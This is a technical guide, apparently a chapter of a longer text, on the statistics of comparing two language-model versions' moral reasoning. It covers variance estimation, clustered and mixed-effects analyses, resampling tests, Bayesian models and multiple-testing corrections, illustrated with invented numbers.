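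To estimate the sampling noise, the researcher calculates *s*(1 − *s*) × *K*/(*K* − 1) for each prompt and version, where *s* is the observed share. The factor *K*/(*K* − 1) is needed because the answers lie closer to their own average than to the true share. With three consequentialist answers out of five, the estimate is 0.6 × 0.4 × 5/4 = 0.30. Averaging these estimates over the prompts gives *σ*² for each version.

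Estimating *ω*² is where a pilot most easily goes wrong. The obvious method is to calculate the observed difference for each scenario and take the variance of these differences. But each one still contains sampling noise. In the invented case, their variance would average 1/12 + (1/3)/5 = 0.15, which is 80 percent too high. A researcher who used 0.15 for *ω*² and then added the sampling noise again would expect the main study to detect 8.5 points instead of 6.8, and might pay for scenarios it did not need. The remedy is to subtract the noise:

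estimated *ω*² = variance of the observed differences − (*σ*²(Old) + *σ*²(New)) / *K*

This correction is still needed with more scenarios, because every scenario has the same excess. Wang showed this by drawing five answers per question from his large MATH500 collection and comparing the estimates with the values from all 1,000 answers per question. Without the correction, the typical error in the estimated data variance was about 70 percent, even with 2,000 resampled questions. In his appendix, Miller calculates *ω*² directly from the averages for each question, which is reasonable only if the earlier data contain many samples per question, as he assumes.

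With 40 scenarios, the estimate of *ω*² has a standard error of about 0.03, so a true value of 0.083 could easily be estimated as 0.05 or 0.12. Those estimates would give detectable shifts of 5.7 and 7.8 points for the main study. If *ω*² is small, the estimate can be negative. The researcher should then plan with a plausible higher value, because a value of zero would imply that a few scenarios are enough. For designs that the formula fits poorly, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) instead simulates comparisons of two models to choose the number of items and the number of responses per item.

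The researcher should use the pilot to estimate the variances, but should set the target difference at the smallest shift that would matter to whoever uses the result. In this pilot, the average difference between Old and New has a standard error of about 6 points, so an observed difference of 10 points could easily come from a true difference of 2. A main study designed to detect 10 points would probably miss a difference that small.

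### Why the researcher should fix the size in advance

Suppose that Old and New do not differ and the researcher collects the data in five equal batches, each with one scenario from every topic. After each batch, the researcher tests all the data collected so far and stops if the result is significant at the 5 percent level. Each test alone has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm across the five tests is about 14 percent. With ten equal batches it is about 19 percent, and a researcher who could continue indefinitely would eventually get a significant result. Stopping at the first significant result also tends to exaggerate the shift, because a result is more likely to be significant when random error has pushed the estimate far from zero.

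Adding samples to the same scenarios creates another problem if the test accounts only for sampling noise. Even if the versions do not differ on average across moral scenarios in general, their average true difference over the 200 scenarios tested will almost never be zero. With the invented *ω*², it would typically be about 2 points in either direction. Enough extra samples would make this difference statistically significant, even though it does not generalize to other scenarios.

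The simplest protection is to write down the number of scenarios, the number of samples and the planned test before collecting the main data, and to analyse the data once. To allow early stopping, the plan can include a fixed number of interim tests with a stricter threshold. For five equally spaced tests, requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each one keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 percent. The researcher can also keep collecting data until the standard error reaches a chosen size. This raises the false-alarm rate little or not at all, because stopping depends on the precision of the estimate and not on how far it is from zero.

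## Testing the difference with prompts as clusters

Suppose that the main run of the invented comparison is complete. Old gave a consequentialist main reason in 1,000 of its 2,000 answers (50 percent) and New in 1,080 (54 percent). A researcher who treats all 4,000 answers as independent would pool the two shares to get 52 percent and calculate

SE = √( 0.52 × 0.48 × (1/2,000 + 1/2,000) ) = 1.58 points

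If we treat ten answers to the same prompt as ten independent draws, the 4-point difference is 2.53 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.011. This calculation is wrong because answers to the same prompt are not independent.

To correct it, the researcher reduces each scenario to one number, New's share of consequentialist answers minus Old's. If seven of New's ten answers and five of Old's are consequentialist, the difference is +20 points. The 200 differences still average 4 points. With the variances assumed for the invented comparison, each difference has a variance of 1/12 + (1/3)/10 = 0.117, or a standard deviation of 34 points. The standard error of their average is 34/√200 = 2.4 points, so the average difference is 1.66 standard errors from zero and the p-value is about 0.10.

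Pairing means taking the difference between the two versions for each scenario, which removes the variation they share. Without pairing, the standard error would be 3.2 points.

The paired calculation still treats the 200 scenarios as independent, although they come from 40 topics. If New has become more consequentialist about lying in general, all five lying scenarios will tend to show it. Suppose that the differences for two scenarios in the same topic have a correlation *ρ* of 0.2. The *design effect* is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average. For *m* scenarios per topic it is

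design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ* = 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8

The standard error grows by a factor of √1.8, from 2.4 to 3.2 points. The difference is 1.23 standard errors, the p-value is about 0.22, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −2 to +10 points. The 200 scenarios carry as much information as 111 independent ones. The minimum detectable shift rises from 6.8 to 9.1 points.

The last column of the table shows how often each analysis would report a significant difference if the versions did not differ on average across moral questions in general.

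| Unit treated as independent | Standard error (invented) | p-value (invented) | False alarms (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1.6 points | 0.011 | 34% |
| Scenario, paired | 2.4 points | 0.10 | 14% |
| Topic, paired | 3.2 points | 0.22 | 5% |

Real design effects can be larger. Miller calculated them for Anthropic models on tests whose questions come in groups. On MGSM, which repeats each mathematics question in many languages, the correct standard error was 1.9 times the naive one. The ratio was 3 on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, but only 1.1 on RACE-H, another reading test. These figures describe one model's score. Shared variation cancels out when two versions are compared, so the researcher has to calculate the correlation from the differences between them, not from either version's shares.

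### Fixed lists and samples of scenarios

The right standard error depends on which scenarios the claim covers. Psycholinguists learned this after a 1973 paper by Clark on what he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs* (Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno, 2025) retells his example. Two researchers test the same hypothesis about language, each with a different sample of 20 words. Both treat their sample as if it were the whole language, and they get statistically significant results that contradict each other.

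Researchers at the time usually accounted for differences between participants but not between words. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson) later reported simulations of tests that account for only one of these sources of variation. In extreme cases, the false-alarm rate was at least ten times the intended rate.

If a company runs the same 200 prompts before every release and only wants to know whether the answers to those prompts have changed, the scenarios are a fixed list. They are a sample if the conclusion is meant to hold for other scenarios that would have served equally well. Topics can be fixed even when the scenarios within them are a sample. For example, a hospital may care about exactly 40 topics but about every case that could arise within them.

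The same 4-point difference gives a different result for each of these claims.

| The claim covers | Standard error (invented) | p-value (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| These 200 scenarios | 1.3 points | 0.002 |
| Other scenarios in these 40 topics | 2.2 points | 0.06 |
| Other scenarios in other topics | 3.2 points | 0.22 |

The researcher can therefore report with some confidence that New gives more consequentialist reasons on these 200 scenarios, but not that it does so on moral questions in general. The naive standard error of 1.6 points is too large for the first of the three claims and too small for the other two.

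Keller and colleagues examined the same problem in NIST's report on benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, testing 22 models on GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). According to NIST, the usual method, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. They are too wide because they include uncertainty from sampling the questions, while benchmark accuracy concerns only the questions in the benchmark. Using the paired standard error of 2.4 points for a claim about only these 200 scenarios would likewise make the interval too wide.

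For generalized accuracy, mixed-effects models gave the narrowest intervals in the GPQA-Diamond results that NIST presents. The narrower intervals depend on assumptions that the simpler methods do not need, though a researcher can check some of them against the data. Mixed-effects models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of language models averaged about 83 percent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on reading simple tables and one on judging logical arguments. They answered individual table questions more consistently than individual logic questions, but their performance varied more across the table questions. Comparing two versions also requires estimating how much the difference between them varies across scenarios and across topics.

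### The mixed-effects model

A logistic mixed-effects model can estimate all of these quantities at once from the 4,000 yes-or-no labels. Let *p* be the probability that an answer's main reason is consequentialist, and let *X* be −½ for Old and +½ for New. Then

ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *β*₀ + *T*₀ + *S*₀ + ( *β*₁ + *T*₁ + *S*₁ ) × *X*

The left side is the *log-odds* of a consequentialist reason. It is 0 when *p* is 50 percent, about 2.2 at 90 percent and −2.2 at 10 percent.

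| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *β*₀ | The log-odds for a typical scenario, midway between the two versions |
| *β*₁ | The average difference between New and Old, which is what the researcher wants to test |
| *T*₀ | How far a topic lies above or below the average for both versions |
| *T*₁ | How far the difference between New and Old on that topic departs from *β*₁ |
| *S*₀ | How far a scenario lies above or below its topic for both versions |
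| *S*₁ | How far the difference between New and Old on that scenario departs from its topic's |

The two *β* terms are *fixed effects*, which would be the same if someone repeated the study with new scenarios. The *T* and *S* terms are *random effects*. The regression treats them as draws from bell curves centred on zero and estimates the width of each curve. *T*₀ and *S*₀ are random intercepts, while *T*₁ and *S*₁ are random version effects, also called random slopes. The equation has no separate term for sampling noise because the regression already treats each label as a weighted coin toss with probability *p*.

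Suppose the regression estimates *β*₁ as 0.16, which would move a share from 50 to 54 percent, and the standard deviation of *T*₁ as 0.6. New would then be less consequentialist than Old on about four topics in ten, even though it is more consequentialist on average.

In the R package lme4, the right side of the model is `version + (1 + version | topic) + (1 + version | topic:scenario)`, with `version` coded as −½ and +½. If scenarios have several wordings, the researcher adds *W*₀ to the intercepts and *W*₁ to the version effects by including the term `(1 + version | topic:scenario:wording)`. With only one wording per scenario, no analysis can separate the effect of the wording from that of the scenario.

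#### What happens without the random version effects

The regression needs *T*₁ and *S*₁ to account for the clustering, though many researchers would assume that *T*₀ and *S*₀ are enough. Because Old and New answer the same scenarios, a random intercept moves both versions' shares up or down together and cancels out in the comparison. The uncertainty about *β*₁ comes from *T*₁ and *S*₁, and a regression that omits them treats their variation as ordinary noise spread over 4,000 independent answers.

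In the invented comparison, a linear regression with random intercepts for scenarios but no random version effects would give a standard error of about 1.4 points. This is even smaller than the naive 1.6 because the intercepts remove variation between scenarios that the naive analysis includes in its error. The p-value would be about 0.004. If the versions did not differ on average, this regression would still produce a significant difference about 41 percent of the time.

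*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) found similar rates in a large simulation. The researchers generated experiments in which 24 participants responded to 12 or 24 items under two conditions, with no average difference between the conditions. The difference was nevertheless significant in 44 to 50 percent of the experiments when the regression had only random intercepts, and in about 6 or 7 percent when it also had random slopes. After the researchers tightened the significance threshold for the random-intercept models to bring false alarms down to 5 percent, those models had less power to detect real effects than the models with random slopes.

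Some comparisons of language models still use regressions with only random intercepts. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) asked several models yes-or-no questions about 200 scientific papers and gave each paper a random intercept, but did not let the differences between models vary from paper to paper. Leaving out that variation tends to produce false differences, so it does not undermine the finding that four models did not differ significantly from the baseline. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) compared versions of Google's Gemini on 428 test items in nine subtests, and describes random intercepts for items and subtests. If a new version improved mainly on two or three subtests, a claim about its general abilities would also need a version effect that varies randomly across subtests.

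### How many random effects to include

Barr and colleagues recommend the *maximal* model, which includes every random effect that the design allows. They argue that the design determines which observations depend on one another, so researchers should not drop a random effect merely because it fails to improve the fit. Small studies often lack the power to detect a random effect that exists. Choosing the random effects after seeing the data also lets researchers pick, even unintentionally, the version that makes their result significant.

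*Parsimonious Mixed Models* (Bates, Kliegl and colleagues, 2015) argues that maximal models are often too complex for the data to support. The paper reanalyses an experiment in which 56 people responded to 32 items under combinations of three conditions. The maximal model required estimating 72 variances and correlations for the random effects alone. The software reached a solution, but it estimated no variation along several dimensions of the random effects. A model with far fewer random effects led to the same conclusions about the experimental conditions.

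The extra terms can also reduce power. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, simulated 50 people responding to 20 items under two conditions, with random slopes too small to detect reliably. The maximal model lost power in this simulation. They recommend starting with that model and removing random effects until a further removal would make the fit significantly worse. They used a lenient significance threshold of 0.2 for this test because the usual 0.05 would remove too many random effects. They report that this rule improved power without increasing false alarms.

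Much of this dispute concerns designs more complicated than the invented comparison, which needs only six random-effects parameters: two variances and a correlation each for topics and scenarios. Bates and colleagues also write that testing an experimental effect requires the corresponding random slope, but the two sides disagree about what to do when the data give little sign that the slope varies.

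For a claim about moral questions in general, it is safer to keep both random version effects whatever the preliminary test shows. With 40 topics, a test at the 5 percent level would detect the invented correlation of 0.2 more than nine times in ten. With eight topics, the test would miss the correlation more than half the time, and dropping the topic effect because of that result would make the interval too narrow. If the software cannot fit the model, the researcher can first drop the correlations between intercepts and version effects, which hardly changed the rate of false alarms in the simulations by Barr and colleagues.

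A model's failure to *converge*, or settle on a solution, is weak evidence that a random effect is absent. *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) questions whether the statistical literature supports that inference. *Confronting Quasi-Separation in Logistic Mixed Effects for Linguistic Data* (2016) gives an example from a study of speech perception, where the standard software converged only after the researchers removed every random effect except an intercept for each listener. A Bayesian version of the model converged with all the random effects, and each had a variance above zero.

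The software can also converge but give misleading results. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) found that a mixed-effects model of weakly clustered yes-or-no data sometimes estimated every random-effect variance as zero, and so gave the same results as an ordinary regression that ignores clustering. Researchers should therefore check the estimated variances before they trust the p-value. If the estimated variance of *T*₁ is zero but the topic averages clearly differ by more than the variation within topics would explain, there is a problem with the fit.

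### Other ways to account for topics

The simplest safe analysis is to average the five differences in each topic and run an ordinary *t*-test on the 40 averages, which requires no mixed-effects model. In the invented comparison, the averages have a standard deviation of about 20 points, which gives a standard error of 3.2 points and a p-value of 0.22. With few observations, a *t*-test uses a stricter threshold than 1.96 standard errors. This approach works well when each topic has the same number of scenarios.

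#### Clustered standard errors

If topics have different numbers of scenarios and the claim concerns the average scenario, the researcher can use Miller's formula for paired, clustered data. With *d* for the difference on a scenario, *d̄* for the average difference and *n* for the number of scenarios, it simplifies to

SE = (1/*n*) × √( Σ over topics ( Σ over scenarios in the topic (*d* − *d̄*) )² )

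The inner sum is large when a topic's scenarios deviate from the average in the same direction, and near zero when the deviations cancel out. The formula does not assume a particular distribution or equal correlations in all topics, but it underestimates the error when there are few topics. With the usual threshold of 1.96, the false-alarm rate is about 6 percent for 40 topics of equal size and 11 percent for eight.

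#### Bootstrapping topics

Li and colleagues resampled single stories, but a *cluster bootstrap* resamples whole topics, with every scenario and answer in them, and recalculates the difference each time. The middle 95 percent of these differences gives the confidence interval. Resampling individual scenarios instead would ignore the grouping by topic and return the standard error to 2.4 points.

The bootstrap is most useful when the outcome has no simple formula for its standard error, such as a share adjusted for the mix of verdicts or for the judge's mistakes. The researcher repeats the whole adjustment on every redrawn dataset. Like intervals from clustered standard errors, bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow when there are few topics.

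#### Flipping the signs of topic differences

Swapping "Old" and "New" within a topic reverses the sign of that topic's average difference. If the version names made no difference, either sign would be equally likely. In a *sign-flip permutation test*, the researcher randomly keeps or reverses the sign of each of the 40 topic differences, recalculates the average, and repeats this about 10,000 times. The p-value is the proportion of these averages that are at least 4 points from zero.

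This test works with few topics and does not require the topic differences to be normally distributed. It does assume that they would be spread symmetrically around zero if the versions did not differ on average. It also cannot produce a small p-value with very few topics. Five topics have only 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. With six topics, the smallest is about 0.03.

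The claim being tested depends on what the researcher shuffles. Swapping the version names for whole topics at a time tests a claim about topics in general. Shuffling the names among the 20 answers to each prompt tests only whether the versions differ on these 200 prompts.

#### Bayesian hierarchical models

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution assigned to each unknown quantity before the researcher sees the data. It combines the prior with the data to produce an updated distribution, the *posterior*. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the UK AI Security Institute's framework for such analyses, which uses the same kind of nested structure as the mixed-effects model above. Each topic's estimate draws partly on data from the other topics, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. The framework is intended partly for expensive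 tests with fewer than 20 results each.

In one example, Luettgau and colleagues estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate as 47 percent on 1,257 coding items and 84 percent on 6,768 reasoning items. Pooling all the items would give 78 percent, mainly because most of the items are reasoning items. The hierarchical model instead gave an overall rate midway between the two estimates, with an interval that included both.

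With so few groups, the prior can strongly affect the interval. In that example, the prior for the variation between coding and reasoning put 95 percent of its probability on standard deviations below 0.2 in log-odds, but the two estimates were about 1.8 apart. This mattered little for the separate estimates, which rested on thousands of items. But with only five topics, using such a narrow prior for how much the difference between Old and New varies across topics could make the overall difference look much more certain than it is. The researcher should also try a wider prior and report whether the conclusion changes.

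HiBayES runs four separate chains of simulated draws from the posterior, and the user should also check that the chains agree. The *R̂* statistic compares them and should be very close to 1.

In their framework, Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as different if their 95 percent intervals do not overlap, and as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. This rule can mislead. Suppose Old's interval runs from 48 to 52 percent and New's, based on far fewer answers, runs from 40 to 70 percent. The versions would count as equivalent, although New could be almost 20 points higher. Researchers can avoid this by calculating the posterior for the difference itself.

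#### Choosing among these methods

The *t*-test on topic averages is a good main analysis for a balanced design such as the invented comparison, and the researcher can use the sign-flip test to check whether the result depends on the shape of the distribution. A mixed-effects model is worth the extra work when the design is unbalanced, when scenarios have several wordings, or when the researcher wants to know how much the change varies between topics. A Bayesian model suits small or complicated studies if the researcher can defend the priors.

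No method can compensate for a small number of topics. If the 200 invented scenarios came from five topics with 40 scenarios each, the design effect would be 8.8 and the standard error 7.2 points. A *t*-test on the five topic averages would then require an observed difference of 2.8 standard errors, or about 20 points, for significance. With so few topics, it is usually better to treat them as a fixed list and limit the claim to them.

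### Prompts where every answer agrees

On some prompts, all 20 answers will give the same kind of reason. This could be common, since Madur's models named the same framework in all three draws on most scenarios.

A *t*-test on topic averages easily handles prompts that show no difference, counting each as zero. Dropping them as uninformative would wrongly inflate the average difference. If 120 of the 200 scenarios showed no difference and the researcher averaged only the other 80, the 4-point difference would become 10 points.

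Logistic regression has more trouble, because a share of 0 or 100 percent has infinite log-odds. If all of New's answers on a topic were consequentialist and none of Old's were, a regression that estimated that topic's difference separately would have no finite estimate. Statisticians call this *separation*, or quasi-separation when the pattern is nearly perfect. Random effects help, because the assumed bell curve pulls extreme estimates towards the average. But if most prompts are unanimous, the results depend heavily on whether that curve is realistic, and the researcher should compare them with the topic averages. A Bayesian prior that makes enormous differences unlikely can also keep the estimates finite.

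### Odds ratios and percentage points

Logistic regression expresses the difference between versions as an *odds ratio*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Old's share of 50 percent has odds of 1 and New's share of 54 percent has odds of 1.17, so the odds ratio between New and Old is 1.17. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses mixed-effects models with a random intercept for each prompt and reports its yes-or-no outcomes as odds ratios.

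An odds ratio is hard to interpret without the starting share. An odds ratio of 1.17 raises a share of 50 percent by 4 points but a share of 90 percent by only 1.4 points.

The odds ratio from a mixed-effects model also measures the change in odds on a given scenario, which is usually larger than the change in the overall odds. Suppose that Old's share is 10 percent on half the scenarios and 90 percent on the rest, and that New doubles the odds on every scenario. The shares rise to 18 and 95 percent, and the overall share rises from 50 to 56 percent. The odds ratio for the overall shares is only 1.3, compared with 2 on each scenario.

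The average change can have opposite signs on the two scales. If a share falls from 50 to 40 percent on one scenario and rises from 98 to 99.5 percent on another, the average share falls by about 4 points. The average log-odds rises by 0.5, because a small change in share near 100 percent is a large change in log-odds.

Most readers want to know how often they will see each kind of reason, so the main result should be the difference in percentage points. With a logistic model, a researcher can calculate each version's predicted share for every scenario, average over the scenarios, and subtract one version's average from the other's. The interval should come from repeating that calculation on bootstrapped data or posterior draws.

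### Three or more framework labels

A study may also label reasons as deontological, virtue-based or other. Separate tests for each label are not independent, because the shares add up to 100 percent and a rise in one means a fall in at least one other.

A *multinomial* mixed-effects model handles all the labels together by comparing each of the others with a reference label. With four labels, it needs three equations, each with its own intercept and version effect. If all six of these terms can vary and correlate across both topics and scenarios, the random effects have 42 variances and correlations. Bates and colleagues warn about this kind of complexity.

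The sign-flip test is an easier solution. For each topic, the researcher records the change in every label's share, for example +4 points for consequentialist reasons, −1 for deontological, −3 for virtue-based and 0 for other. The researcher then averages each label's changes across topics, squares the averages and adds them up to get a single measure of how much the mix has changed. To test this measure, the researcher repeatedly flips topics at random, reversing all four signs in a topic together to preserve the connection between the labels, and calculates how often the flipped data give a measure at least as large. A significant result shows that the mix of reasons has changed, but the researcher still needs the separate shares to describe how.

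### Comparing a series of versions

Comparing four releases of a model in pairs takes six tests, and running each at the 5 percent level raises the chance of at least one false alarm. In a simulation by Mandujano Reyes with four equally good models and 400 shared questions, at least one of the six tests was significant 19 percent of the time. A *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, reduced this to about 4 percent. A single overall test of whether all the models were equal gave a false alarm 5 percent of the time.

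Mandujano Reyes recommends starting with the overall test and comparing individual models only if it is significant. He tried this on six open models that answered the same 1,497 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, with accuracies from 23.8 to 29.1 percent. The overall test was clearly significant. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did after it. A mixed-effects model confirmed only two of those three. The third narrowly missed the threshold of 0.0033 with a p-value of 0.0034, so the conclusion about that pair depended on which of two reasonable methods he used.

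His mixed-effects model needs an extension for the question asked here, because it has random intercepts for subjects and questions but no random effect for how each language model's relative performance varies across subjects. He presents Miller's formula for paired, clustered differences as a special case, but an intercept shared by all language models cancels out when one's score is subtracted from another's. His regression therefore implies that the differences within a subject are uncorrelated, whereas Miller's formula is designed to measure that correlation. This matters little for a claim about those 14 subjects, but a claim about moral topics in general would require version effects that vary by topic and by scenario.

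With six versions, letting every version vary freely requires estimating 21 variances and correlations for topics and another 21 for scenarios. It is easier to choose the comparisons in advance and run a *t*-test on the topic averages for each one, with a Bonferroni correction. Comparing consecutive versions takes five tests, each with a threshold of 0.01, while comparing all 15 pairs lowers the threshold to 0.0033. A researcher who cares most about the change since a particular release can compare every later version with that one. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* used Dunnett's test, which is designed for comparisons with a single baseline.

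Comparing only neighbouring versions can miss gradual change. If the consequentialist share rises by 2 points with each of five updates, no single step is likely to be significant when the standard error is 3.2 points. The total rise of 10 points is about three standard errors, assuming the standard error is the same when comparing the first and last versions. To look for a steady trend, the researcher can fit a straight line through the six shares in each of the 40 topics and test whether the average slope differs from zero.

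## Testing many topics without reporting chance findings

Testing each of the 40 topics separately can help show where New gives more consequentialist reasons than Old, but it is likely to produce false alarms. If the model has not changed and the tests are independent, each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, so the researcher should expect 40 × 0.05 = 2 significant topics. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 percent. Two significant topics out of 40 are therefore no evidence of a change.

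Other fields have the same problem. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* describes a study that made 90 comparisons between the sexes and found five significant differences, when chance alone would produce 4.5.

### Counting the hidden tests

A study usually contains more tests than its results section shows. Suppose a researcher uses four framework labels, three temperatures, two system prompts and two judges. With 40 topics, that makes 40 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 1,920 possible tests. At a significance threshold of 0.05, an unchanged model would give about 96 significant results on average, whether or not the tests are independent. If the researcher publishes only the clearest result, its p-value has to be adjusted for all 1,920 tests.

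A researcher can create the same problem without running every test. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) discusses a study claiming that attractive parents have more daughters. Girls made up 52 percent of the babies of parents rated "very attractive" and 44 percent of everyone else's, with a p-value of 0.015. But the survey rated attractiveness on a five-point scale and in three waves, and Gelman and colleagues count 20 comparisons that the study could just as plausibly have reported. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests lowers the threshold to 0.0025, so the result is no longer significant. After seeing the data, someone comparing Old and New could similarly merge two topics or drop a judge whose labels look odd.

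### Two error rates

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false finding in a family, a set of tests that the researcher treats together. The *false discovery rate* is the expected proportion of reported findings that are false, counting the proportion as zero if the researcher reports nothing.

If no topic has changed, every finding is false, so the family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate both equal the probability of reporting any finding. The two rates differ when some topics have changed. For example, a list with 20 real changes and one false one counts as a failure under the family-wise error rate, while the false discovery rate uses the proportion of findings that are false, which is 1 in 21.

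### Three corrections on ten p-values

The table shows ten invented p-values, one per topic, and the threshold that each has to meet under three corrections.

| Rank | p-value (invented) | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
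| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.060 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |
| Topics reported | 6 without correction | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The **Bonferroni** correction uses a threshold of 0.05/10 = 0.005 for every topic. Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, prove that this keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5 percent. Each unchanged topic has a 0.5 percent chance of a p-value below 0.005, and there are at most ten such topics, so the chance of at least one false positive is at most 10 × 0.5 = 5 percent. The proof doesn't require independent tests, because the sum of the probabilities is an upper limit however the tests are related, although Gelman and colleagues write that the correction implicitly assumes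 independence.

**Holm's procedure** also controls the family-wise error rate. The researcher compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here 0.001 and 0.004 pass and 0.012 fails, the same result as with Bonferroni. If the third p-value had been 0.006, it would have passed under Holm but not under Bonferroni. Holm never yields fewer findings than Bonferroni and needs no extra assumptions, so it is the better default for tests. Bonferroni is still convenient for planning a sample size or widening confidence intervals.

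Chandrahas applied the Holm correction to all 36 pairwise comparisons of nine models' published MMLU scores. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, each with a corrected p-value of 0.065. A standard calculation puts all three p-values below 0.03 before correction. Because the other 33 differences were large and already significant, Holm multiplied the smallest of the three remaining p-values by only 3, whereas Bonferroni would have multiplied it by 36. Chandrahas had only overall scores, so he could not pair the models' answers to each question. A paired test might well find significant differences between some of these neighbours.

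**Benjamini-Hochberg** controls the false discovery rate. The researcher compares each p-value with a threshold of its rank × 0.05/10, finds the last row in the table that passes, and reports that topic and every topic above it. Here that is the fourth row, because 0.018 is below 0.020 and every later p-value is above its threshold. If the third p-value had been 0.016, above its threshold of 0.015, the researcher would still report that topic because the fourth row passes.

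If the researcher reports every topic with a p-value up to 0.018, ten unchanged topics would contribute at most 10 × 0.018 = 0.18 false findings on average, which is 4.5 percent of the four reported. Including the fifth topic would raise this to 0.30 out of five, or 6 percent, exceeding the limit. With a limit of 10 percent, the procedure would report seven topics, one more than uncorrected testing at the 5 percent level would report.

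### Choosing the correction and the family

Holm suits a list in which one false entry would do real damage, such as a public statement naming the topics on which a company's model has changed its moral reasons. For a list of topics to investigate further, Benjamini-Hochberg is more suitable because a few false leads add some extra work, while a missed topic may never be examined again.

The false discovery rate applies to the list as a whole, so a reader can't pick out one topic and assume it has a 5 percent chance of being false. Adding obvious findings also makes it easier for doubtful ones to pass. Suppose the researcher adds ten topics with tiny p-values to the ten in the table. The topic with a p-value of 0.030 moves from rank 5 of 10 to rank 15 of 20. Its threshold rises from 0.025 to 0.0375, so it becomes a finding even though its p-value is the same.

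The result also depends on which tests the researcher puts in the family. Fukui applied the Holm correction separately to eight families of three tests, one for each combination of model and language. The smallest corrected p-value was 0.0176, which implies about 0.006 before correction. With all 24 tests in one family, it would have been about 0.14, and none of the three significant results would have remained significant. Separate families make sense if each combination of model and language is a separate question, but a claim that ethical instructions affect some model in some language draws on all 24 tests.

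Pawitan and Sjölander show that the need for correction depends on what researchers declare in advance. They discuss a cancer drug study with ten outcomes. The smallest p-value, 0.007, was for a measure of how well patients function in daily life, and a Bonferroni correction raises it to 0.07. If the researchers had named that measure as their main outcome before collecting the data, the p-value would have needed no correction. They also note an awkward consequence, which is that a second team given only this variable could call the same data significant.

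*Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board*, a guide from a dental research journal, recommends choosing a single primary outcome in advance. In the invented comparison, the primary outcome would be the overall difference in the consequentialist share, tested at the 5 percent level. The researchers would treat the 40 topics as a separate family of tests and state this in their report.

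### Correct p-values come first

All these procedures assume the p-values are valid. If the researcher calculated them with the wrong clusters, correcting for 40 tests will not fix them.

Suppose the researcher wants to make claims about topics in general, including untested scenarios, but treats a topic's 50 answers from each version as independent. The naive standard error for a topic is about 10 points. With the invented variances, including the correlation of 0.2 within topics, the correct one is 13.7 points. If no topic has changed on average, each naive test has a 15 percent chance of a false positive, which gives about six false positives across 40 topics. A Bonferroni correction reduces this to about 0.7, but the chance of at least one false positive is still 52 percent instead of the intended 5 percent.

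A *t*-test on the topic's five scenario differences would use the right clusters but have little power. To be significant, the mean difference must reach 2.8 standard errors at the 5 percent level and 8.1 at the Bonferroni threshold for 40 tests. The invented study is therefore better suited to claims about the five tested scenarios in each topic. Even for those claims, the Bonferroni threshold raises the minimum detectable shift from 23 to 33 points.

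### When the tests are related

Sampling noise is independent across topics because every answer is a separate draw. But all 40 topics share the same judge, instructions and servers. If the judge recognises New's consequentialist reasons more easily, the estimate for every topic will be too high. No correction for multiple testing removes this kind of error, so the human labels are still necessary.

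Positive correlation makes false findings come in groups. Suppose the 40 test statistics have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, for instance because of random variation in conditions that all topics share. The average number of false findings is still two, but the chance of at least one falls from 87 percent for independent tests to 57 percent. When false findings occur, there are 3.5 on average instead of 2.3. Several topics moving in the same direction may therefore have a single cause and should not count as several confirmations.

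Framework labels are related because their shares add up to 100 percent. With only two labels, consequentialist and other, testing either label's share gives the same p-value, so the researcher should count the two tests as one. With three or more labels, the p-values differ, but the shares still tend to move in opposite directions.

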